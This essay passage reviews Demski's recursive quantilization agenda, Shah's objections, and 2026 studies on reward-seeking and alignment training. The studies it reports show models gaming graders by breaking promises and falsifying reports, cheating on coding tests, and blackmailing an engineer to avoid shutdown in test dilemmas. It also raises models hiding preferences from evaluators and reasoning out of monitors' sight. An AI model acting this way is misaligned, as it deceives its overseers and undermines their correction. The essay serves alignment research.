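In *Learning Normativity*, Demski wanted the system to learn the value function, the trusted set and the fraction as well. In his first version, each candidate is a bundle of all three and an answer to the task. In each round, the system draws three bundles. It takes the value function from one, the trusted set from another and the fraction from the third, and quantilizes with these to produce a new bundle. It repeats this until the mix of bundles stops changing, then takes its answer from a bundle in that mix. People can give feedback on any part of a bundle, and the system uses that feedback to revise its beliefs about which starting mix to use.

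This version failed on reinterpretable feedback because the system converts each piece of feedback into an update that it never revises, even if it later learns that the feedback was noise.

It also failed on whole-process feedback, because feedback on the final mix could not affect malicious bundles that had done their damage in earlier rounds and disappeared. People could remove individual bundles from the starting mix, but the system would learn nothing general from these removals, because no earlier round had selected those bundles. The only solution Demski could see was to assume that the starting mix was already stable, but he didn't know how to find such a mix without running possibly malicious code.

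His December 2020 version, in *Recursive Quantilizers II*, borrows the loop from iterated amplification but replaces the assisted human with quantilization. The candidates are now question-answering systems, and the process goes as follows:

1. People supply a trusted set of these systems and a first value function, which takes their feedback literally.
2. A quantilizer selects systems from the trusted set.
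3. Developers train a faster model to produce systems like the selected ones.
4. Two systems from this model supply the next value function and the next trusted set, and the quantilizer runs again.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until another round changes nothing.

The feedback includes ordinary questions and answers, and examples of people inspecting a system's code or reasoning and marking parts of it as bad. No system judges itself. Demski thought this version could satisfy both demands he had described as in tension. The first round takes all feedback literally, so people can always rule out a bad habit there. Later rounds can interpret the same feedback more cleverly and use written comments.

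This works well only if all the feedback is available at the start. In practice, people would watch the system and add feedback as problems appeared. By then, the system might have gone through enough rounds to confidently classify their feedback as mistaken. Demski expected developers would often restart training from scratch early on, with all the new feedback included, but he wanted a proper engineering solution.

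### Could people correct HCH?

Iterated amplification relies on a person in every round. Demski thought this might make it safer but might also limit its abilities, since everything depends on the person's skill at breaking problems down. Recursive quantilization begins by imitating people and then allows any improvement in how the system reasons. If people decided that HCH was the ideal way to reason, the system should end up approximating HCH.

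A commenter on the agenda post noted that *Learning the prior* can use people with AI help, so some people in an HCH tree could suggest feedback and others could decide how far they endorsed it. The commenter thought the goal should be a mechanism that nobody can expect to improve on. Demski agreed, and wanted this property built in, so that anyone who could describe an improvement could tell the system, which would take it into account. He did not think HCH qualified, because people who noticed systematic flaws in its reasoning "would not be able to systematically correct them".

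The commenter replied that HCH does have this property if each copy has enough time, the tree is deep enough and natural language can express all the reasoning required. Others had asked Demski whether his improvements could simply be advice to the human in HCH.

Advising Hugh would fix some flaws in HCH. If people notice that HCH splits up big decisions and never weighs the parts against each other, they can tell Hugh to assign a copy to do that. The fix reaches the whole tree because every copy is Hugh with the same instructions. But a warning might not stop Hugh from favouring the first option he hears. His copies might still follow a written procedure for better reasoning, much as a person can run a computer program by hand. This may be why the commenter wanted a deep tree. Recursive quantilization could instead select a system without the bias, if its judges could recognise one.

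Demski responded to the suggestion about advice mainly by discussing safety. He argued that HCH is safe only if Hugh follows certain restrictions, such as never simulating an unrestricted search through a large set of hypotheses, and nobody has listed them all. He also imagined a future language model that predicts text using concepts no human has. A safe HCH could not use those concepts, because people are supposed to be able to understand every step.

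He conceded that recursive quantilization also needs restrictions and might lose the same concepts. But he argued that this would happen only if no reasoning that people approve of could ever support using them, even after many rounds of improvement. In that case, he thought, no robustly aligned method could use them either. This last step assumes that an aligned method must win human approval in roughly the way his does, which supporters of other approaches need not accept.

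Demski also acknowledged that amplification allows a kind of feedback at all levels, because developers can train the system to answer questions about values, about how to learn values, and so on. But the answers help only if the person at the centre asks for and uses them. He later said that iterated amplification can correct for errors in human judgment "in spirit", though particular versions might not. So the disagreement is mostly about how many corrections a person could put into words and safely follow, and the replies to Demski do not settle that.

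Another commenter suggested combining amplification with process-level feedback. A person assisted by an earlier version of the model would examine the current version's reasoning, and the model would learn from these judgments and also learn to make them itself. The commenter compared this to relaxed adversarial training, in which an overseer looks for signs that a model would misbehave in situations that developers cannot reproduce in training. Demski agreed that the setup could do a version of what he wanted, but he was looking for the general learning theory, which he thought might later offer insights for neural networks.

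### Risk that compounds

By the time Demski published the second version, he had begun to doubt the quantilizer, the building block of his proposal. A quantilizer limits the chance of catastrophe to *c*/*q*, where *c* is the fraction of trusted options that would be catastrophic and *q* is the top fraction it picks from.

Suppose 0.1% of the trusted options are catastrophic and the quantilizer picks from the top 5%. Out of 10,000 options, 10 are catastrophic and 500 are in the top 5%. In the worst case, all 10 are among the 500, so the chance of picking a catastrophic option is at most 2%, however bad the value function is.

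If the output of each round becomes the trusted set for the next, the second round starts with a risk of up to 2%, so its bound is 2% ÷ 5% = 40%. The third round's bound is 800%, which is meaningless. The real risk could stay low, but there is no longer a guarantee that it will, and that guarantee made quantilizers attractive. This example simplifies Demski's scheme, in which sampled systems propose each new trusted set and value function. A commenter compared the problem to evolution, in which an organism can't change itself much but its descendants can become almost anything.

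Demski's other worry was that useful systems are rare among random ones. If only one in a million random systems fits people's feedback well enough, *q* has to be about one in a million, and catastrophic systems have to be much rarer than that. He expected the opposite, because many systems would have values that were coherent but wrong. One bad value function could also lead to the selection of a bad system in the next round, and that system would then supply the value function or trusted set for later rounds.

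He suggested some repairs in a follow-up comment. The quantilizer could sample only small changes to the current system, so that it has to improve a good system rather than find one. Each round would have to produce an improvement, perhaps in several respects at once, and the process would stop if it couldn't. Demski also suggested requiring each round to have half the previous round's chance of catastrophe. If the first round carried a 2% risk, the total over any number of rounds would stay below 4%, since 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … never reaches 4.

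But earlier systems in the chain would estimate these risks, and one bad estimate could lead to catastrophe. "Small change" is also hard to define. A system might keep its current values and still prefer a successor with the opposite ones. Designers could also check how similar its successors are, and how similar their successors are, but each extra check makes suitable changes harder to find. Demski hadn't worked out how the risks would add up, and said the halving rule might be a bad proposal.

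### Beliefs as a market

Demski listed other faults in quantilizers. They choose one system at a time instead of combining experts with different knowledge, put little emphasis on beliefs about the world, and rebuild their concept of good reasoning in every round. His later formal work uses a different structure that seems better suited to these problems. *Pointing at Normativity* collects the 2020 posts with later ones, including *Complete Feedback* (2024) and *Judgements* (2025), the last entry as of May 2026.

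Both posts build on logical induction, a theory that treats beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. Traders buy and sell according to their own strategies, and those that make money gain more influence over prices.

Feedback is complete, in Demski's sense, if a trainer can insert any trader into this market. Demski had argued in 2020 that rewards alone cannot rule out manipulation, because they never count against the hypothesis that whatever the user rewards is good. With complete feedback, the trainer could insert a trader that cancels out any trader acting on that hypothesis, for example by selling ten shares whenever that trader buys ten.

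Complete feedback mainly addresses process-level and whole-process feedback, because the trainer can oppose any part of the system's reasoning. It is also relevant to reinterpretable feedback, because the system accepts all past feedback but can learn to distrust future feedback that it would get by manipulating people. Demski called complete feedback necessary but not sufficient for safety, since the trainer still has to recognise manipulative traders.

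He left two technical questions open. The first was what such a system could guarantee about its learning, and the criterion of learned generalization depends on the answer. He suggested letting traders bet on one another's influence, which might help the market learn which kinds of trader to distrust. The second was how to stop the system from manipulating people without giving it a reason to modify itself to ignore feedback it wrongly considers corrupt. He had tried to resolve much the same tension in 2020.

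*Judgements* treats evidence and prediction as one kind of thing. Suppose Alice buys a share at 40 cents and later sells it to Bob for 60. Her purchase is both a prediction that the price will rise and evidence that earlier prices were too low. Bob's purchase is also a prediction, and it is evidence that Alice was right. The judge who settles a bet is another trader, with unlimited money, who pushes the price to $1 or to zero. Other traders can provide weaker evidence, for example by keeping the price of a claim at 5 cents or more.

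This deals most directly with imperfect and uncertain feedback, because a person's label can move a price without setting it permanently, and later evidence can move it back. Demski thought handling such feedback mattered for training AI. Developers can train models well on mathematics because they can check the answers. On vaguer questions, the feedback on an answer may be no more reliable than the arguments for it, so he wanted systems that can weigh the feedback and the arguments against each other.

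The two posts address the 2020 criteria about levels less directly. Claims about how to judge evidence could presumably be traded in the same market as ordinary claims, which would allow learning at many levels and sharing between them. But neither post has a rule for choosing actions. The quantilizer provided that rule and was his main response to imperfect loss functions.

Demski also suggested that logical induction could describe how people revise their philosophical views, with intuitions serving as fallible evidence. A commenter objected that proofs constrain the probabilities in mathematics, but only the starting intuitions do so in philosophy. People with different intuitions could then reach different conclusions even on questions that ought to have one right answer.

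## Does an AI need to learn from feedback at every level?

Rohin Shah doubted that an AI needs to learn from feedback at every level, and his exchange with Demski in early 2021 was the longest that the agenda drew. He was already sceptical of ambitious value learning, which aims for a full account of human values that is good enough for a very capable AI to optimise. Some of that scepticism carried over to Demski's proposal.

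### Shah's case against ambitious value learning

In his Value Learning sequence, a series of Alignment Forum posts by him and others that began in 2018, Shah argued that an AI needs a model of people's mistakes if it is to get them what they want better than they can themselves. Without one, it can only copy what they do. Armstrong's result shows that an AI cannot learn this model from behaviour alone, and a model that designers write by hand will be wrong somewhere. The AI will then treat some mistakes as preferences. For example, if the model leaves out forgetfulness, the AI will conclude that a woman who keeps leaving her umbrella at home enjoys getting wet.

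Shah also questioned whether anyone needs the full account. It would be needed if an AI received one utility function at the start and pursued it forever. He compared this to programming a car to drive between two cities without sensors, which would work only if the programmer could predict the weather, the road surface and every other driver. With sensors, a much cruder plan is enough. Shah thought people could similarly keep correcting an AI as it went, and he favoured more modest targets, such as following human norms.

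Shah reviewed the agenda in January 2021 in the Alignment Newsletter, his digest of research, and Demski answered in the comments on *Recursive Quantilizers II*. Shah suspected that the proposal was as ambitious as the value learning he had criticised, though he said he might quickly change his mind.

### Feedback that people may be unable to give

Demski wanted people to be able to give feedback at every level. Shah thought people were bad at giving it at the higher levels, because in the abstract they often miss things that would be obvious in a concrete case. For example, someone might approve the rule "trust the more confident expert" and notice the problem only when they see a confident expert who is trying to sell a product.

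Demski agreed that this was a significant barrier, since people would have to say something useful about a fair number of levels. But he said the system only had to be able to handle feedback at every level, not receive it at every level. It could generalise from the levels people did comment on. For example, a lesson about not manipulating people applies both to giving answers and to judging them.

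Shah asked what use it was to handle feedback that never came, and whether Demski would be happy with a system that stopped at level five if people turned out to be unable to give feedback at level six or above. Demski said it depended on why they couldn't. If people just couldn't hold six levels in their heads, he would want the system to reason as if it had the feedback they would have given with better memories, provided they agreed that better memories make for better reasoning. He warned that the most natural way to extend human judgment upwards is to predict that people would be hopeless at level six and then copy them, so people would have to teach the system not to do that.

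He also suggested that what people do at one level is evidence of what they endorse at the next. Someone who always checks a second source probably thinks checking is good practice. This inference fails for habits people don't endorse, so the system would need examples of those too.

Shah was "super on board" with reasoning at all levels and agreed that a fixed cap would be a mistake. But he couldn't see how Demski's recursive quantilizers would carry a lesson from one level to another, and Demski admitted that the post didn't explain it. Demski replied that each candidate system has to be compact but able to handle questions at any level, so it cannot store a separate lesson for each one. That is a reason to expect some generalisation, but not necessarily the right kind, since a compact system could also learn to say whatever its judges like to hear at every level.

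### Which feedback comes first

Shah also objected that the ideal version of Demski's design receives all its feedback at the start, which he thought was too hard for people to provide. Demski replied that he meant the process to be interactive. Shah answered that the first few pieces of feedback would then determine how the system interpreted the rest, and it could settle early on a policy of ignoring later feedback.

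Demski's solution was to restart training whenever new feedback arrived. Suppose that after giving 100 corrections, people notice that the system has begun to dismiss complaints as the product of bad moods, and they add a correction against this. The system may dismiss that correction too if training continues, but if training restarts, all 101 corrections shape the first value function, so candidates that dismiss complaints do badly in the first round. Later rounds reinterpret all 101 together, and the order in which people gave them doesn't matter.

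Shah replied that early feedback might still lock in a bad interpretation. Demski agreed this was true of the design he had published but said it was "pretty solidly wrong" for one that restarts. Shah still didn't follow and said he would need to write the system out in pseudocode to find the misunderstanding, but he doubted they would learn much from it.

Demski was right that restarting training removes the effect of the order in which feedback arrives, but it requires a full training run for every correction, which he called intractable. He suggested teaching the system to approximate the result of a restart. The system would have to learn this early in training, so Shah's point still held, as Demski acknowledged. Restarting also doesn't guarantee that later rounds will interpret the whole pool of feedback well.

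Something like the effect Shah described does occur in language models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about their model spec, a developer's statement of how a model should behave. This training came after the models had learned to predict general text and before the usual alignment training. Two models that then went through identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which spec the documents had discussed. Early material can therefore change what a model learns from later training. Li and colleagues also used such documents to substantially reduce misbehaviour in tests where a model acts on its own.

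### When most people make the same mistake

Shah's broadest objection was that a good-enough way of interpreting feedback would do. If a system had a decent notion of being helpful, or of being corrigible (open to correction), then "it seems like we're probably fine". He thought it often helped just to treat feedback as uncertain, and he gave the example of Boltzmann rationality, a standard model of how people choose. It makes the probability that a person takes action *a* depend on the utility *u*(*a*) that she places on it:

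P(*a*) ∝ exp(*u*(*a*))

The best action is the most likely to be chosen, but every action has some chance, so a single odd choice doesn't ruin the estimate. Developers commonly use the same formula to turn people's comparisons of two answers into scores for training a language model.

Demski thought this example supported his own side. The model works for current systems, he said, but it has to conclude that the most common choice is the one people value most. With two options, the formula gives

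*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*) = ln(P(*a*) / P(*b*))

In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. If 70% of people make this mistake, an AI that uses Boltzmann rationality to infer which answer people want will find a preference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, for the wrong answer. If only 30% made it, the AI would find an equally strong preference for the right answer.

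More responses wouldn't help. After a thousand of them, the AI would be almost certain that people prefer 10 cents. Many versions of the model include a number for how reliably people choose, but any positive value changes only the size of the inferred preference, not its direction. The AI needs other information, such as the fact that people who see the puzzle worked through agree that the answer is 5 cents. It could then treat the 70% as evidence about how people handle puzzles.

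Shah totally agreed with the criticism. His answer was that developers should update the model of human choice as AI systems became more capable.

### Does the trained system inherit the flaw?

Shah's best argument distinguished a training method from the system it produces. OpenAI researchers had used Boltzmann rationality to train a language model to summarise text. Shah pointed out that the same method could train GPT-3 to interpret instructions by inferring what the speaker probably meant. The training would still rely on a crude model of people, but the trained system would have a better one. It could apply that model at every level, much as people apply the same rules of thumb to many kinds of question. He thought the remaining danger was that the network might not have learned the intended concept at all. He saw no particular reason why it would learn the right thing at level one and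 fail higher up, so he asked what Demski's scheme added to ordinary learning from comparisons.

Demski replied that learning from comparisons doesn't account for errors people would admit to, such as judging more harshly before lunch. This doesn't fully answer Shah's argument, because a language model may well have learned about tired judges from its training text. But training rewards the model for matching the judgments people gave, including the ones before lunch. Whether the model later corrects for this bias depends on how it generalises, and neither Shah nor Demski had evidence about that.

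They also disagreed about how far an alignment method has to scale. Demski thought corrigibility involves many levels, because a corrigible system has to be cautious about whether it is cautious enough. Shah accepted that some such property must survive whenever a system modifies itself or builds a successor, and that it must also hold in unusual conditions such as a pandemic. But he thought developers could start with a safer and less useful property. For example, they could train a classifier to recognise a list of acceptable situations, have the system fall back on a safe default everywhere else, and extend the list over time. If this approach failed to scale, the system would be too restricted to do its job, and people would notice.

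Shah rejected the idea that a method must work at every level of capability. He preferred methods whose failures people could notice and fix before going further. He added that this would not work for systems that behave well only until they are powerful enough to misbehave.

Demski worried about systems even slightly smarter than any human. Small advantages can bring very large rewards, so a system that wrote a little better than every human author could gain enormous influence. If its values were slightly wrong, it might also steer alignment research in a bad direction. Shah objected that this scenario starts after the failure has already happened. He argued that developers would have inspected the system's thinking, tested it in hypothetical situations and used earlier versions to help. He expected any bad tendency that remained after these checks to have little effect.

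Demski then asked how developers would know how capable the system was. GPT-3 could imitate many different people, which in a sense takes more ability than any one of them has, so its performance on a single task understated what it could do. Developers might rely on checks suited to a system five times as intelligent as a human when the actual system was much more intelligent than that. Shah thought that some checks might still work after computing power, data and model size had increased by many orders of magnitude. He saw this as the crux of the disagreement, and neither of them could settle it.

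By the end, each had conceded some points. Shah agreed that any fixed way of interpreting feedback would probably fail in a sufficiently powerful system, although he expected some to keep working well beyond human ability. He also liked Demski's argument that recursive quantilization does as well as the limits of human reasoning allow, and he thought this was a more achievable goal than learning at all levels. Demski said he had been describing an ideal and had not thought much about which criteria were strictly necessary. He also accepted that the agenda might depend on solutions to other problems that would be enough for alignment on their own.

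But he thought developers would eventually reach his approach anyway. Each time they tired of designing a level by hand, they would have the system learn it, and in the end they would want to automate that step too. If he was right, Shah's gradual improvements would lead to the same place, and the question would be how much of the theory researchers need in advance.

### Learning the goal or learning the grader

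Shah had said that the real danger was a network that failed to learn the intended concept. Demski's argument about wireheading rests on one such failure, in which a system traces its reward to the physical button rather than to what people value. A comment under *The Pointers Problem* extends the argument to nearly all feedback on outputs, because any part of a system that models the feedback process will score very well and so never be discouraged.

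Researchers can now look for this in language models. The following studies are relevant to Demski and Shah's disagreement, though they were not designed to test Demski's agenda.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) starts from much the same problem as Demski. In training, an automated grader scores a model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that pursues high scores behaves exactly like one that pursues the intended goal. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader.

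They took snapshots from a training run for o3, an OpenAI model, before any safety training. They then trained two copies of each snapshot on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. The conflict matters because a model that read only about the grader's preference might assume that everyone else shared it. In the main test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, and then it can complete its coding task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

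| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The shift was also specific to the grader. On harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, later snapshots more often followed the grader over users, leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents set two of those three against each other, the snapshots' choices changed much less over training.

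Højmark and colleagues also tested models that had learned to cheat on coding tests during training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The grader's supposed preference for one coding style shifted the behaviour of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, by an average of 33 percentage points before that training and 86 points after it. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

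*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives a simpler example. A user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of text mentions a grader that rewards even ones. A late snapshot of the model reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4.

These results are good evidence that the failure Demski described can happen, and that more training on outputs can make it worse. But they come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the snapshots had not had the safety training a released model would receive. They also don't show that feedback at every level would have prevented the problem. Shah could fairly reply that this is the danger he named, and that researchers noticed it, as he hoped they would. But Højmark and colleagues are unsure that their method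 will keep working, because a more capable model might recognise that its beliefs were planted and hide its preferences. Demski had the same worry about checks that work only up to a certain level of ability.

His own remedy was process-level feedback, but the study suggests that feedback on written reasoning alone would miss some cases. In tests designed to bring out this behaviour, the o3 snapshots wrote about graders in 30 to 32% of their transcripts, while their final actions targeted the grader in 39 to 42%.

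### Training that carries over

Shah had bet that a simple training method could produce a system whose understanding went beyond the method. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea at Anthropic. The tests were fictional dilemmas in which a model has a strong goal and an unethical way to pursue it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them.

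Training a model on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in the test, in which an assistant behaved well, reduced its rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much text it fell to about 1%. But training on examples this similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits.

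Training on advice carried over best. In this dataset, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant helps them think it through, so the model never sees an AI facing such a choice itself. Training on 3 million tokens (small pieces of text) of this data matched the best result from the direct training, which had needed about 85 million, and did better on a broader assessment. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In other experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvements from such documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

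This favours Shah on one point. Ordinary training on text, with a fixed loss function, taught a model something it applied in a very different setting. Demski could point out that examples with reasons worked much better than examples of good behaviour alone, though this wasn't process-level feedback in his sense, because the reasons were explanations written for the user and nobody was correcting how the model reached its decisions. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating, which is closer to the problem in the o3 snapshots.

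Such successes do not seem to be typical, either. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This counts against relying on a simple method to teach an AI to interpret feedback well, although Demski's scheme also depends on lessons carrying over from one level to another.

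Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) at Anthropic, also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If this trend continues, people who want to correct how a model thinks will have less of its reasoning to read. They would need tools that inspect its internal activations directly, and Lindsey's team now puts more of its effort into such monitoring.
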